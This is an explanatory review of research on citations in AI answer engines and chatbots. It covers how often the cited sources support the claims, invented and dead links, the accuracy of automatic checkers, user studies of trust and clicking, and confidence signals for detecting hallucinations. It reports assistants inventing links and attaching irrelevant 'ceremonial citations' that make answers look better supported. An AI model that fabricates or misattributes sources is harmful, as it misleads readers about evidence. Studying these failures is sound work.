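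In a study published the same year, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, all of whom criticised answer engines for crediting claims to the wrong source or misinterpreting the right one. The experts asked the engines partly about their own fields, so they could recognise misreadings that most users would miss.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which led the research, published a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to 30 news questions, which the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had generated in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%.

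The 31% covers several of the four failures. It includes answers with no sources, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page. Gemini also often named a broadcaster as its source but linked to other sites. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave an explanation "according to CBC News" with five links, none of them to CBC. The instructions may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The judges knew their own organisations' reporting well, but they also had a stake in how chatbots treated it.

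The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many links as "ceremonial citations", which suggest thorough research but don't support the claims. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the name "Gulf of America", but the answer referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps. A reader who judged the answer by its number of sources would have thought it better supported than it was.

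Only the BBC's own answers can be compared over time. The share with a significant problem of any kind, not just sourcing, fell from 51% in its earlier February 2025 study to 37%. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), said the organisers wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event that July, still gave the October 2025 figures.

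### Dead links and invented ones

Several assistants in the EBU study invented web addresses on broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who clicked on one would think it had quietly deleted an article. Readers would see the same error page if an article had been deleted, but that would suggest an out-of-date search index rather than a link made up by the model.

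Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used software to distinguish dead links from invented ones. It requested each cited page and, if the page did not open, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If the archive had no copy, the researchers counted the link as invented. The archive is incomplete, so they will have counted some links to real pages as invented.

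They applied this to the answers that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each model's links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were apparently invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate of both. It averaged 113 links per question, or about 15 apparently invented links per report. OpenAI's deep research mode averaged 41 links per question, of which 10.1% failed but only 3.5% were apparently invented. Neither a long reference list nor the deep research label was a sign that the links were reliable.

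Three newer or still-current models then answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Links failed 4.2% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's failure rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Each model's maker has since released a better one.

Dead links are the easiest of the four failures to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of links the tool confirmed as dead fell below 1% for each model. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or charged for access, but 89% of a sample of these turned out to be live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, so 7.5% of its links were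 still dead at the end.

Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model could replace an invented page with a real one on the same subject that doesn't support the claim. An obvious error would then become one that readers can find only by reading the page. Teams that repair links should therefore also check that the new pages support the claims.

### Three in ten citations, or one in nine claims

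Two studies from 2026 measured support for more citations than human judges could easily check. Seo and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, covering subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. They collected answers from ten models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini compare each citing sentence with its page. It scored 761,495 pairs from 1 to 5 and gave 30.6% of them a 1 or 2, meaning that the sentence distorted the page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model.

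Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, with few partial distortions. Seo and colleagues call the failures fabrications, which may be too strong in some cases because they could download only 58% of the distinct pages, and a downloaded copy can lack text that was on the page when the model's search tool retrieved it.

Seo and colleagues also scored whether each source was suitable for its subject, so that a personal blog could pass on cooking but fail on medicine. 27.1% of citations failed, and models that chose more suitable sources tended to represent them less accurately. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources far less often but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. One possible reason is that a blog post written to answer the exact question gives the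 model a sentence to paraphrase, while an official page may cover the subject without quite stating the answer. Seo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the companies' search systems. In either case, a team that measures only whether sources support the answer could favour a product that accurately repeats unsuitable sources.

Xu and colleagues examined the 7,583 Google AI Overviews that appeared for their trending searches in March and April 2026. They used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split these summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the pages its summary cited.

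| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one source has 2023) |
| Contradicted by a source | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) |
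| Absent from every source | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. A typical overview contains 12 claims, so a larger share of the overviews, 58%, had at least one unsupported claim. Citations are best at exposing contradicted claims, because a reader who opens the right page will find the correct fact. A reader who looks for AXS and finds nothing learns only that the claim may be wrong.

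The cited sources probably supported some of the 11% of claims that news coverage, such as *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), presented as unsupported. The researchers' software did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, and many of the doubtful claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every such claim, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had often changed by the time the software fetched the page, which is why only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported. Health had the highest rate of supported claims, at 95%.

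Other choices made the test lenient. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. The Oscars claim passed as vaguely supported although its source gave 10:30 as the finishing time of the 2025 ceremony, so a reader who wanted the year to match would have failed it.

These differences explain much of the gap between one in nine and three in ten. Seo and colleagues judged every pairing of a sentence and a page, so a sentence with one good link and two useless ones counted as two failures. Xu and colleagues would have passed that sentence. The 89% in the Google study doesn't mean that support has risen from the 51.5% of 2023, because Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences and counted only the citations within them. If a sentence contained three independent facts, each with an 89% chance of support, the whole sentence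 would pass only about 70% of the time. Answer engines may well have improved since 2023, but no audit has repeated that year's test.

### Citations added after the answer

A page can support a sentence even if the model never used it to write that sentence. Some systems write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Gao and colleagues that retrieves evidence for a finished text, then edits the text to reflect and cite that evidence. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's legal tool also added citations after writing its answers. A model with pages in its prompt can do much the same without a separate step, by generating a claim from its training and then citing a plausible page.

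Whether a system searches before or after it writes hardly matters to a reader confirming one date, as long as the cited page is sound. But a system that writes first may choose a page because it agrees with the answer. Suppose a model wrongly writes that the footbridge opened in 1971. A search for the bridge and that year may find the one local blog with the same mistake, and the sentence then passes all four checks. If the model had read the ten best pages before writing, it might have found that nine of them gave 1968. Editing the answer to fit the evidence helps only if the search finds those nine pages.

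Engineers also have reason to check whether the model took an answer from the cited page, because a better collection of documents won't correct mistakes the model makes from memory. They can test this by changing the date from 1968 to 1975 in the copy of the page they give the model and asking again. If the answer still has 1968, the model did not take the date from that page. Deleting the page is a weaker test, since another page may contain the same date.

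The audits of support examined only finished answers, so they can't show where a sentence came from. Rao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from four OpenAI models with search. Every failed link from these models also lacked an archived copy, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the links did not come from real search results. But each model had only about 18 to 35 failed links, and even an invented link does not prove that the model ignored the pages it retrieved.

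### How accurate automatic checkers are

The workers in the 2023 study took about four minutes per answer and earned a dollar for each answer that had citations. At that rate, a company could check a sample but not every answer, so the 2026 studies used models as judges.

Xu and colleagues tested each step of their checker against two human annotators. When the checker split overviews into claims, only 1.7% of the claims were faulty, but it missed about one fact in six, and those facts were never checked for support. The annotators also reviewed 100 of its verdicts on support, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 verdicts of conflict, contradiction or absence. Both mistakes were among the 40 claims that the checker had passed, and in both it had overstated the support.

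Even a small error rate among the claims the checker passed can matter a lot, because those claims are so common. If 5% of them were really unsupported, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, not 11%, and the checker would have missed nearly three in ten of them. This is a pessimistic reading, because the checker's mistakes may only have been rating vaguely supported claims as clearly supported. Two mistakes in 40 are also compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

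Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, as their judge. They compared its verdicts with those of three people on 200 examples for each kind of judgment and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.79 and 0.88, which is good but could still mean many mistakes among 761,495 verdicts. The choice of judge can also change the result. In Mohammadi's pilot, the stronger of two judges found far more unsupported additions.

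Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a checker avoids errors caused by the text both were given. Xu and colleagues' annotators judged claims against the same stored references as the software. If the software had failed to fetch the paragraph containing a fact, a careful person would have agreed that the fact was absent. A team validating its own checker should therefore let reviewers open the live page, preferably on the day the system wrote the answer. The reviewers should spend most of their time on claims that the checker passed, since any errors it missed will be among them. If 5% of those claims turned out to be wrong, reviewing 400 instead of 40 would narrow the margin of error to about two percentage points either way.

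## Whether citations help readers catch wrong answers

The audits show what readers would find if they followed every link, but citations also affect people who never follow them, because a row of links can make an answer look well researched. Three user experiments seem to have conflicting results on the overall effect. In one, links helped people reject wrong answers. In the other two, links raised trust in the answer, and people hardly seemed to notice when some of the links were useless.

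### Links that helped, on questions chosen to mislead

In the experiment that found a benefit, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was correct half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, both, or neither. Participants could not search the web, so the links were their only outside evidence.

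The links came from the answer engine Perplexity. To get links for the wrong answers, the researchers asked it why each wrong answer was right, but the pages it returned were still real, relevant and generally accurate. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, and d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are calculated from those percentages.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
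|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Adding links to a bare answer raised d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by 0.49. It hardly changed c, a measure of how readily they accept answers overall. Adding an explanation raised c by about 0.25, with or without links, but had no consistent effect on d′, so explanations made people more accepting of answers without reliably helping them spot the wrong ones.

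Two of the d′ values are negative because most people get these questions wrong unaided, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves. In the best condition, links alone, people ended up with the right answer 52.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything Theta wrote.

Most generated answers include an explanation, so the last two rows are closest to real use. In those rows, links raised d′ by only 0.27. If we treat every judgment as independent, the margin of error is about ±0.32, so this gain could be due to chance. For answers without explanations, the gain was 0.49, well above the margin of 0.30. Kim and colleagues found no significant sign that explanations weakened the effect of links on acceptance, but a difference of this size would be easy to miss with 308 people.

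People may miss an error even when an explanation visibly contradicts itself. Three explanations did so, including the one about water in skin and lungs, and people accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, only slightly less than the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation. They also rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 on average for how well they justified the answer. The contradictions seem to have removed the reassuring effect of an explanation without making people much more suspicious, though three questions are too few to be sure. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but they did not test this.

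### What the people who clicked got out of it

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. People opened a link for 26% of the answers with links, and did so no more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues behaved similarly. They had a search button and used it mostly out of habit.

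People who opened a link were better at judging Theta's answers than people who had links and ignored them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When Theta was right, they accepted its answer 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.8%. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, of 0.57 with a click and −0.03 without.

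Clicking may not explain the whole difference, because people chose whether to click. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1), and people that careful might have done better even without links. The researchers assigned only the links at random, so only the comparison between answers with and without links shows cause and effect.

Averaged over answers with and without explanations, links raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 19.5% to 27.5%. People clicked links for only a quarter of these wrong answers, so if clicking had produced the entire eight-point gain, it would have to have led about 32 of every 100 people who clicked to the right answer. But only 37 of every 100 who clicked got the answer right, which would mean that just five would have done so without clicking, far fewer than in any other group. Some of the benefit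 therefore probably reached people who never clicked. Perhaps they read the web addresses, or perhaps the links made them think for longer.

Even people who opened a page accepted 63% of the wrong answers, perhaps because the page lacked the crucial fact or they failed to find it there. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people by video as they questioned ChatGPT and thought aloud. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant first accepted its answer, then checked a source, noticed the mistake and corrected it. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

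In the main experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because the answers had no links. This could not have helped them catch wrong answers, because the experiment assigned links at random. It would rarely help with current chatbots either, because most of their replies include links. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots to cite their sources and found at least one web address in 85% to 98% of replies, depending on the model.

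### Trust in links that lead nowhere

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were up to three sentences long and came with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw links found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about mortgages.

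Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so five citations may raise trust little more than one does.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, which could be due to chance. Yet it is hard to see how most participants could have told the two kinds apart. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and its address was visible only when someone moved the mouse over it, which people did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For those few checks to explain the 0.27-point difference, each would have had to lower trust by nearly three points, but answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged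 7.55 for trust.

The gap between relevant and random citations may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in each group. The analysis overstates the certainty of such differences because it treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Combining the two kinds of citation is probably safer, and gives a rise of about 0.4 points in ratings, even though hardly anyone inspected the bracketed numbers.

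People who checked a citation rated their trust in the answer lower. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they have doubts. Checking could also have lowered their trust if they found an irrelevant link. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but people who found a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less, which suggests that many of them were already sceptical.

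Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. They showed everyone the same text of Google's generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Of the participants, 814 saw the answers without links, 785 saw them with links, and the rest saw other designs. Everyone rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

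Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The effect was very small, but it remained statistically significant when the researchers compared it with differences produced by randomly reshuffling people among the groups. Participants were also slightly more willing to share answers that had links.

Li and Aral then tested whether bad links reduced trust. They replaced one link with a bad one in three of seven answers, chosen at random for each person. The replacement was broken for five of the questions and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw but were no more likely to notice a bad link there.

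The paper concludes that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". The experiment shows only that one bad link among several does little damage to trust, because the other links in each altered answer were still good. A reader who tried one of those had no reason to suspect the rest. Readers might trust an answer less if all its links were invented, at least if they clicked on one.

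In this experiment's most troubling result, links significantly raised trust in a wrong answer that the researchers had not altered. Google's reply about how governments fight inflation wrongly included measures against deflation, such as raising public spending and cutting taxes. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", and anyone who read that title carefully would have seen the mistake.

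### How the three results fit together

The experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer. Kim and colleagues asked people for their own final answer and marked it right or wrong. They also asked for ratings, and the results were much like the others'. From those ratings alone, they too might have concluded that links mainly reassure people. Adding links to a bare answer raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong.

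A rise in trust is not necessarily harmful. If most of ChatGPT's replies to Ding's participants were correct, 8.1 may have been a more appropriate trust rating than 7.7. Neither trust experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, so they can't show whether citations made people worse at telling them apart. They do show that the rise did not depend much on what the links led to.

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and relevant, so a person who opened one had a fair chance of learning something. But Seo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that in current products, a substantial minority of citations or claims lack support. Nobody seems to have repeated Kim's experiment with bad links, which Kim and colleagues warn could make wrong answers more credible.

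The participants in the two studies also had different reasons to check. Kim's participants had to commit to an answer on a subject they knew little about, with no other way to look it up, while Ding's participants only had to move a slider. This may partly explain why Kim's participants opened links for 26% of answers and Ding's hovered over them for 10%.

Together, the results suggest that good links help some of the readers who follow them, but make many others more confident even though they learn nothing from the links. If so, how well a product's citations expose errors depends heavily on how many of its users follow them.

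### How often people click

Outside experiments, readers rarely open the sources that an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had installed tracking software. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18% of their searches brought up an AI Overview, and only 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a source the summary cited.

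People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary was present, in 8% of page visits compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Searches that bring up summaries are longer than other searches and more often phrased as questions. The differences in behavior remained when the researchers allowed for this and for each person's habits, but the data are observational and cannot prove that the summaries caused them.

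Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* had reported the main findings in July 2025. Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The 1% figure is probably too low, because the researchers reran the searches in April instead of recording the pages people saw, and they collected only the first three sources of each summary. They will have missed some clicks on sources that had changed or were further down the list. The true rate would still have to be many times higher than 1% to match the experiments.

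In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references.

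| Study | What people were doing | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first study | Thinking aloud on a video call | Opening a source | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Answering hard questions online | Opening a link | 26% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging chatbot answers | Clicking a reference | 12% at most |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to their own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% |
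| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday searching | Opening a cited source | 1% |

The studies calculated these rates in different ways, so small differences between the rates mean little. But people clearly check citations much more when a researcher is watching or has asked them to judge accuracy. A team that measures clicks only in a laboratory will overestimate how often its users check.

Everyday users often have good reason not to click. Someone looking up a film's release date loses little if the answer is wrong, and may recognise a correct one on sight. But the difference in click rates matters when applying Kim's result to everyday use. In Kim's study, links raised the rejection of wrong answers by eight percentage points, and participants clicked links on about a quarter of answers. If the benefit were proportional to clicking, a 1% click rate would reduce it to about a third of a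 point. The real benefit may be larger, since some of it seems not to have required a click, but the reassuring effect of links doesn't require one either.

### Putting the evidence where people will see it

If few people open links, a designer can bring the evidence to them. The eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) considered sources very important but complained about the effort of checking them. To check a source, the reader has to leave the answer, wait for a page, find the relevant sentence and compare it with the claim.

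Many chatbots already save people the first two steps. All nine products that Ouyang and Narechania surveyed in July 2025 put references in the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one. The students hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that people look at evidence more readily when it takes less effort. But a preview with only a title and a site name helps people judge the publisher without showing them whether the source supports the claim.

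A more ambitious design shows the supporting evidence beside each claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop. When a user points at a figure such as "31.3%", a panel shows the steps that produced it, for example selecting mobile visitors from South Africa and then subtracting the share who reached the checkout from the share who put something in their basket. Showing the calculation follows the same principle as quoting a passage from a cited web page.

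In the first of two experiments, 90 people who worked with data rated ten correct claims on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 2.55 among those who saw the panel and 0.93 among those who saw no evidence. A third group saw the computer code behind the figures and gave an average of 2.44. Of its 30 members, 17 were beginners at programming or had never done any, so many of them probably could not follow the code in detail. Yet the code reassured readers almost as much as the panel, which was designed for them to understand. Because every claim was correct, the experiment could not show whether the panel or the code would have exposed a mistake.

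In the second experiment, with 90 new people, four of the ten claims were wrong. One stated that email brought in 45% of the traffic from customers aged 45 to 70, when the figure was for customers of all ages. People rated the wrong claims less accurate with the panel than with code or with nothing. But the design also highlighted each wrong claim in red, along with the part of the panel that conflicted with it, so participants did not have to notice the missing age filter themselves. The result supports accurate error warnings backed by evidence. It doesn't show that people would catch the same errors from the panel alone, which a version without the red marks would have tested.

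The red marks were also always right, because the researchers had planted the errors and knew where they were. In practice, Law and colleagues intend a second AI system to do the checking. That system would miss some errors and show the claims containing them in blue, the color used for verified claims.

For answers drawn from web pages, the equivalent is a passage copied from the source and placed beside the sentence that cites it. This could help the people in Kim's experiment who opened a page and still accepted the wrong answer, if they had trouble finding the fact. It could also bring back a failure signal. If the software allowed only text that appears on the page, a claim the model filled in from memory might have no passage beside it, and readers would see that it was missing without clicking.

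A quoted passage can still mislead readers if the model picks the sentence that best matches its claim and leaves out context that undermines the claim. Magesh and colleagues describe a case involving Second Life in which a legal tool treated a judge's description of a company's announcement as the court's own view. A one-sentence quotation could have made that mistake look well supported. The passage would need enough surrounding text to show that the judge was describing the company's statement, but longer passages take more time to read.

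Expandable evidence is a compromise that shows readers only as much as they ask for. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that unfold inside the answer, first to an excerpt from the source and then to evidence in the works that the excerpt cites. In a laboratory study, people who used these citations wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims and remembered evidence they had come across, with about as much effort as discussing the papers with a chatbot. But revising a claim requires people to engage with the evidence, so the study shows that the design helps those who have decided to check, not how many everyday users would expand the citations. Warren and colleagues cite research in which putting evidence behind dropdown buttons improved people's engagement with sources, but those people were also checking facts as their main task.

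A simpler change would be to put the sources above the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest this because people clicked on sources a little less often when there was an explanation. The rate fell from 27.9% to 22.1% for wrong answers and from 28.2% to 25.0% for right ones, though the overall difference could be due to chance. Readers who see a fluent explanation first may feel that the question is settled. Nobody has tested the new order in a controlled comparison. Two of the products that Ouyang and Narechania surveyed, including Anthropic's Claude, already placed references before the answer, but the survey couldn't isolate the effect of position because it had only 12 students and the products differed in too many other ways.

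Removing the explanation entirely is the only one of these changes for which we can use Kim's data to estimate the effect on how often people accept wrong answers. When answers came with links but no explanation, people accepted 68.2% of the wrong ones, compared with 76.9% when they had both. But they also accepted fewer right answers, 73.4% instead of 79.9%. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, removing the explanation would lead to better decisions only if more than about 43% of answers were wrong. If 10% were wrong, accepting a wrong answer would have to be nearly seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one. These figures assume that people would behave as they did on Kim's unusually misleading questions. Hiding explanations therefore seems a poor choice for most products, but it could make sense for one that gives drug doses.

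## Producing a confidence signal that tracks error

Few readers open citations, so designers have also tried putting a warning on the answer itself, such as a percentage or a coloured mark on doubtful words. These confidence displays need software that can estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong without knowing the right one.

### Calibration and ranking

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The table shows an invented system that has answered 1,000 questions.

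| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 points |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 700 | 560 | 80% | 10 points |

This system is overconfident at every level. Its expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 9.5 points.

Confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for finding errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Because every answer gets the same score, the score can't help an interface choose which answers to flag.

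A flag needs good ranking, meaning that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC measures how well software separates right answers from wrong ones, roughly as d′ does for readers.

A system that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix, because a developer can grade a sample of answers and rescale the confidence numbers to match how often the answers were right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 practice questions for each. But this rescaling keeps the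 answers in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

### Five sources of confidence

Suppose someone asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist and the model outputs "1874". The confidence signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model calculated for each token as it generated the answer. If the year consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole year is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Longer answers get lower products just because they are longer, so developers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.36 = 0.6. Villavicencio and colleagues coloured each word according to one minus its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.4 would show 60% uncertainty.

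These probabilities need no extra computing, but some companies don't release them. They also mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. A model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", although all three mean the same thing (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). The probabilities vary widely in how well they rank answers. On multiple-choice factual questions, Kumaran and colleagues report a ranking score of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

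A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words, but many models give a high number every time. Small models report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared five models on questions about tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average confidence of 88.9%, while the other four averaged 95 to 99%. Only Gemini's percentages ranked answers well, with a score of 0.812.

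A variant asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence signal. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), this ranked a Llama model's answers much better than the model's stated percentages did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered the ranking score from 0.812 to 0.507, so a team has to test it on its own model.

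The third source is agreement among repeated answers. Farquhar and colleagues ask the same question ten times, letting chance vary the choice of tokens, and sort the replies into groups by meaning. Two replies belong together if each logically implies the other. They then calculate the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each group. A simpler version of the method estimates it as the group's share of the replies. If six replies gave 1874, three gave 1847 and one gave 1871, the semantic entropy would be about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average ranking score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

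The grouping sometimes goes wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the software put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every answer needs ten extra replies and many comparisons. For a longer text, the software first has to split it into claims and write questions for each one.

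Detectors can also read the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it calculates while writing. A developer trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the states that accompany wrong answers. This may work better than asking the model how confident it is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in these numbers that tracked accuracy well and was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the model's stated percentage.

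*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) had another model look up the names, dates and citations in long generated answers, then used the results to train probes that read the generating model's internal states. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had a ranking score of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no delay. But collecting the labels is expensive, and outside developers can read the internal states only of open models.

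Probes may not work on new subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on six subject areas and found that they did worse on subjects they weren't trained on. Answers written from retrieved passages could be a bigger problem. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, most of them based on internal states or repeated answers. The best probes scored about 0.91 on one set of freely written answers, but on answers written from retrieved passages, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. That second set had only 500 answers, with a fifth held back for testing, so the test could have missed a weak signal. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a probe with a good published score will work on a product that searches before it answers.

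Hussain and Kantarcioglu also explain why some published scores are too high. Four of the six test sets put the answer text in the prompt. On one of these, a program that only compared the wording of the right and wrong answers scored 0.98 without using the model.

The most direct method is to have software check each claim against retrieved text, much as the citation audits did. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, which is too slow to do while an answer is being written. To test their own labelling system, which makes this kind of check, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. Like a citation, such a check can't expose a mistake that also appears in the retrieved text.

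### Errors that the model repeats

The first four signals come from the model that wrote the answer, and they are weakest when that model makes the same mistake every time. If the model has learned a common misconception, all ten replies may repeat it, which would make the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such errors.

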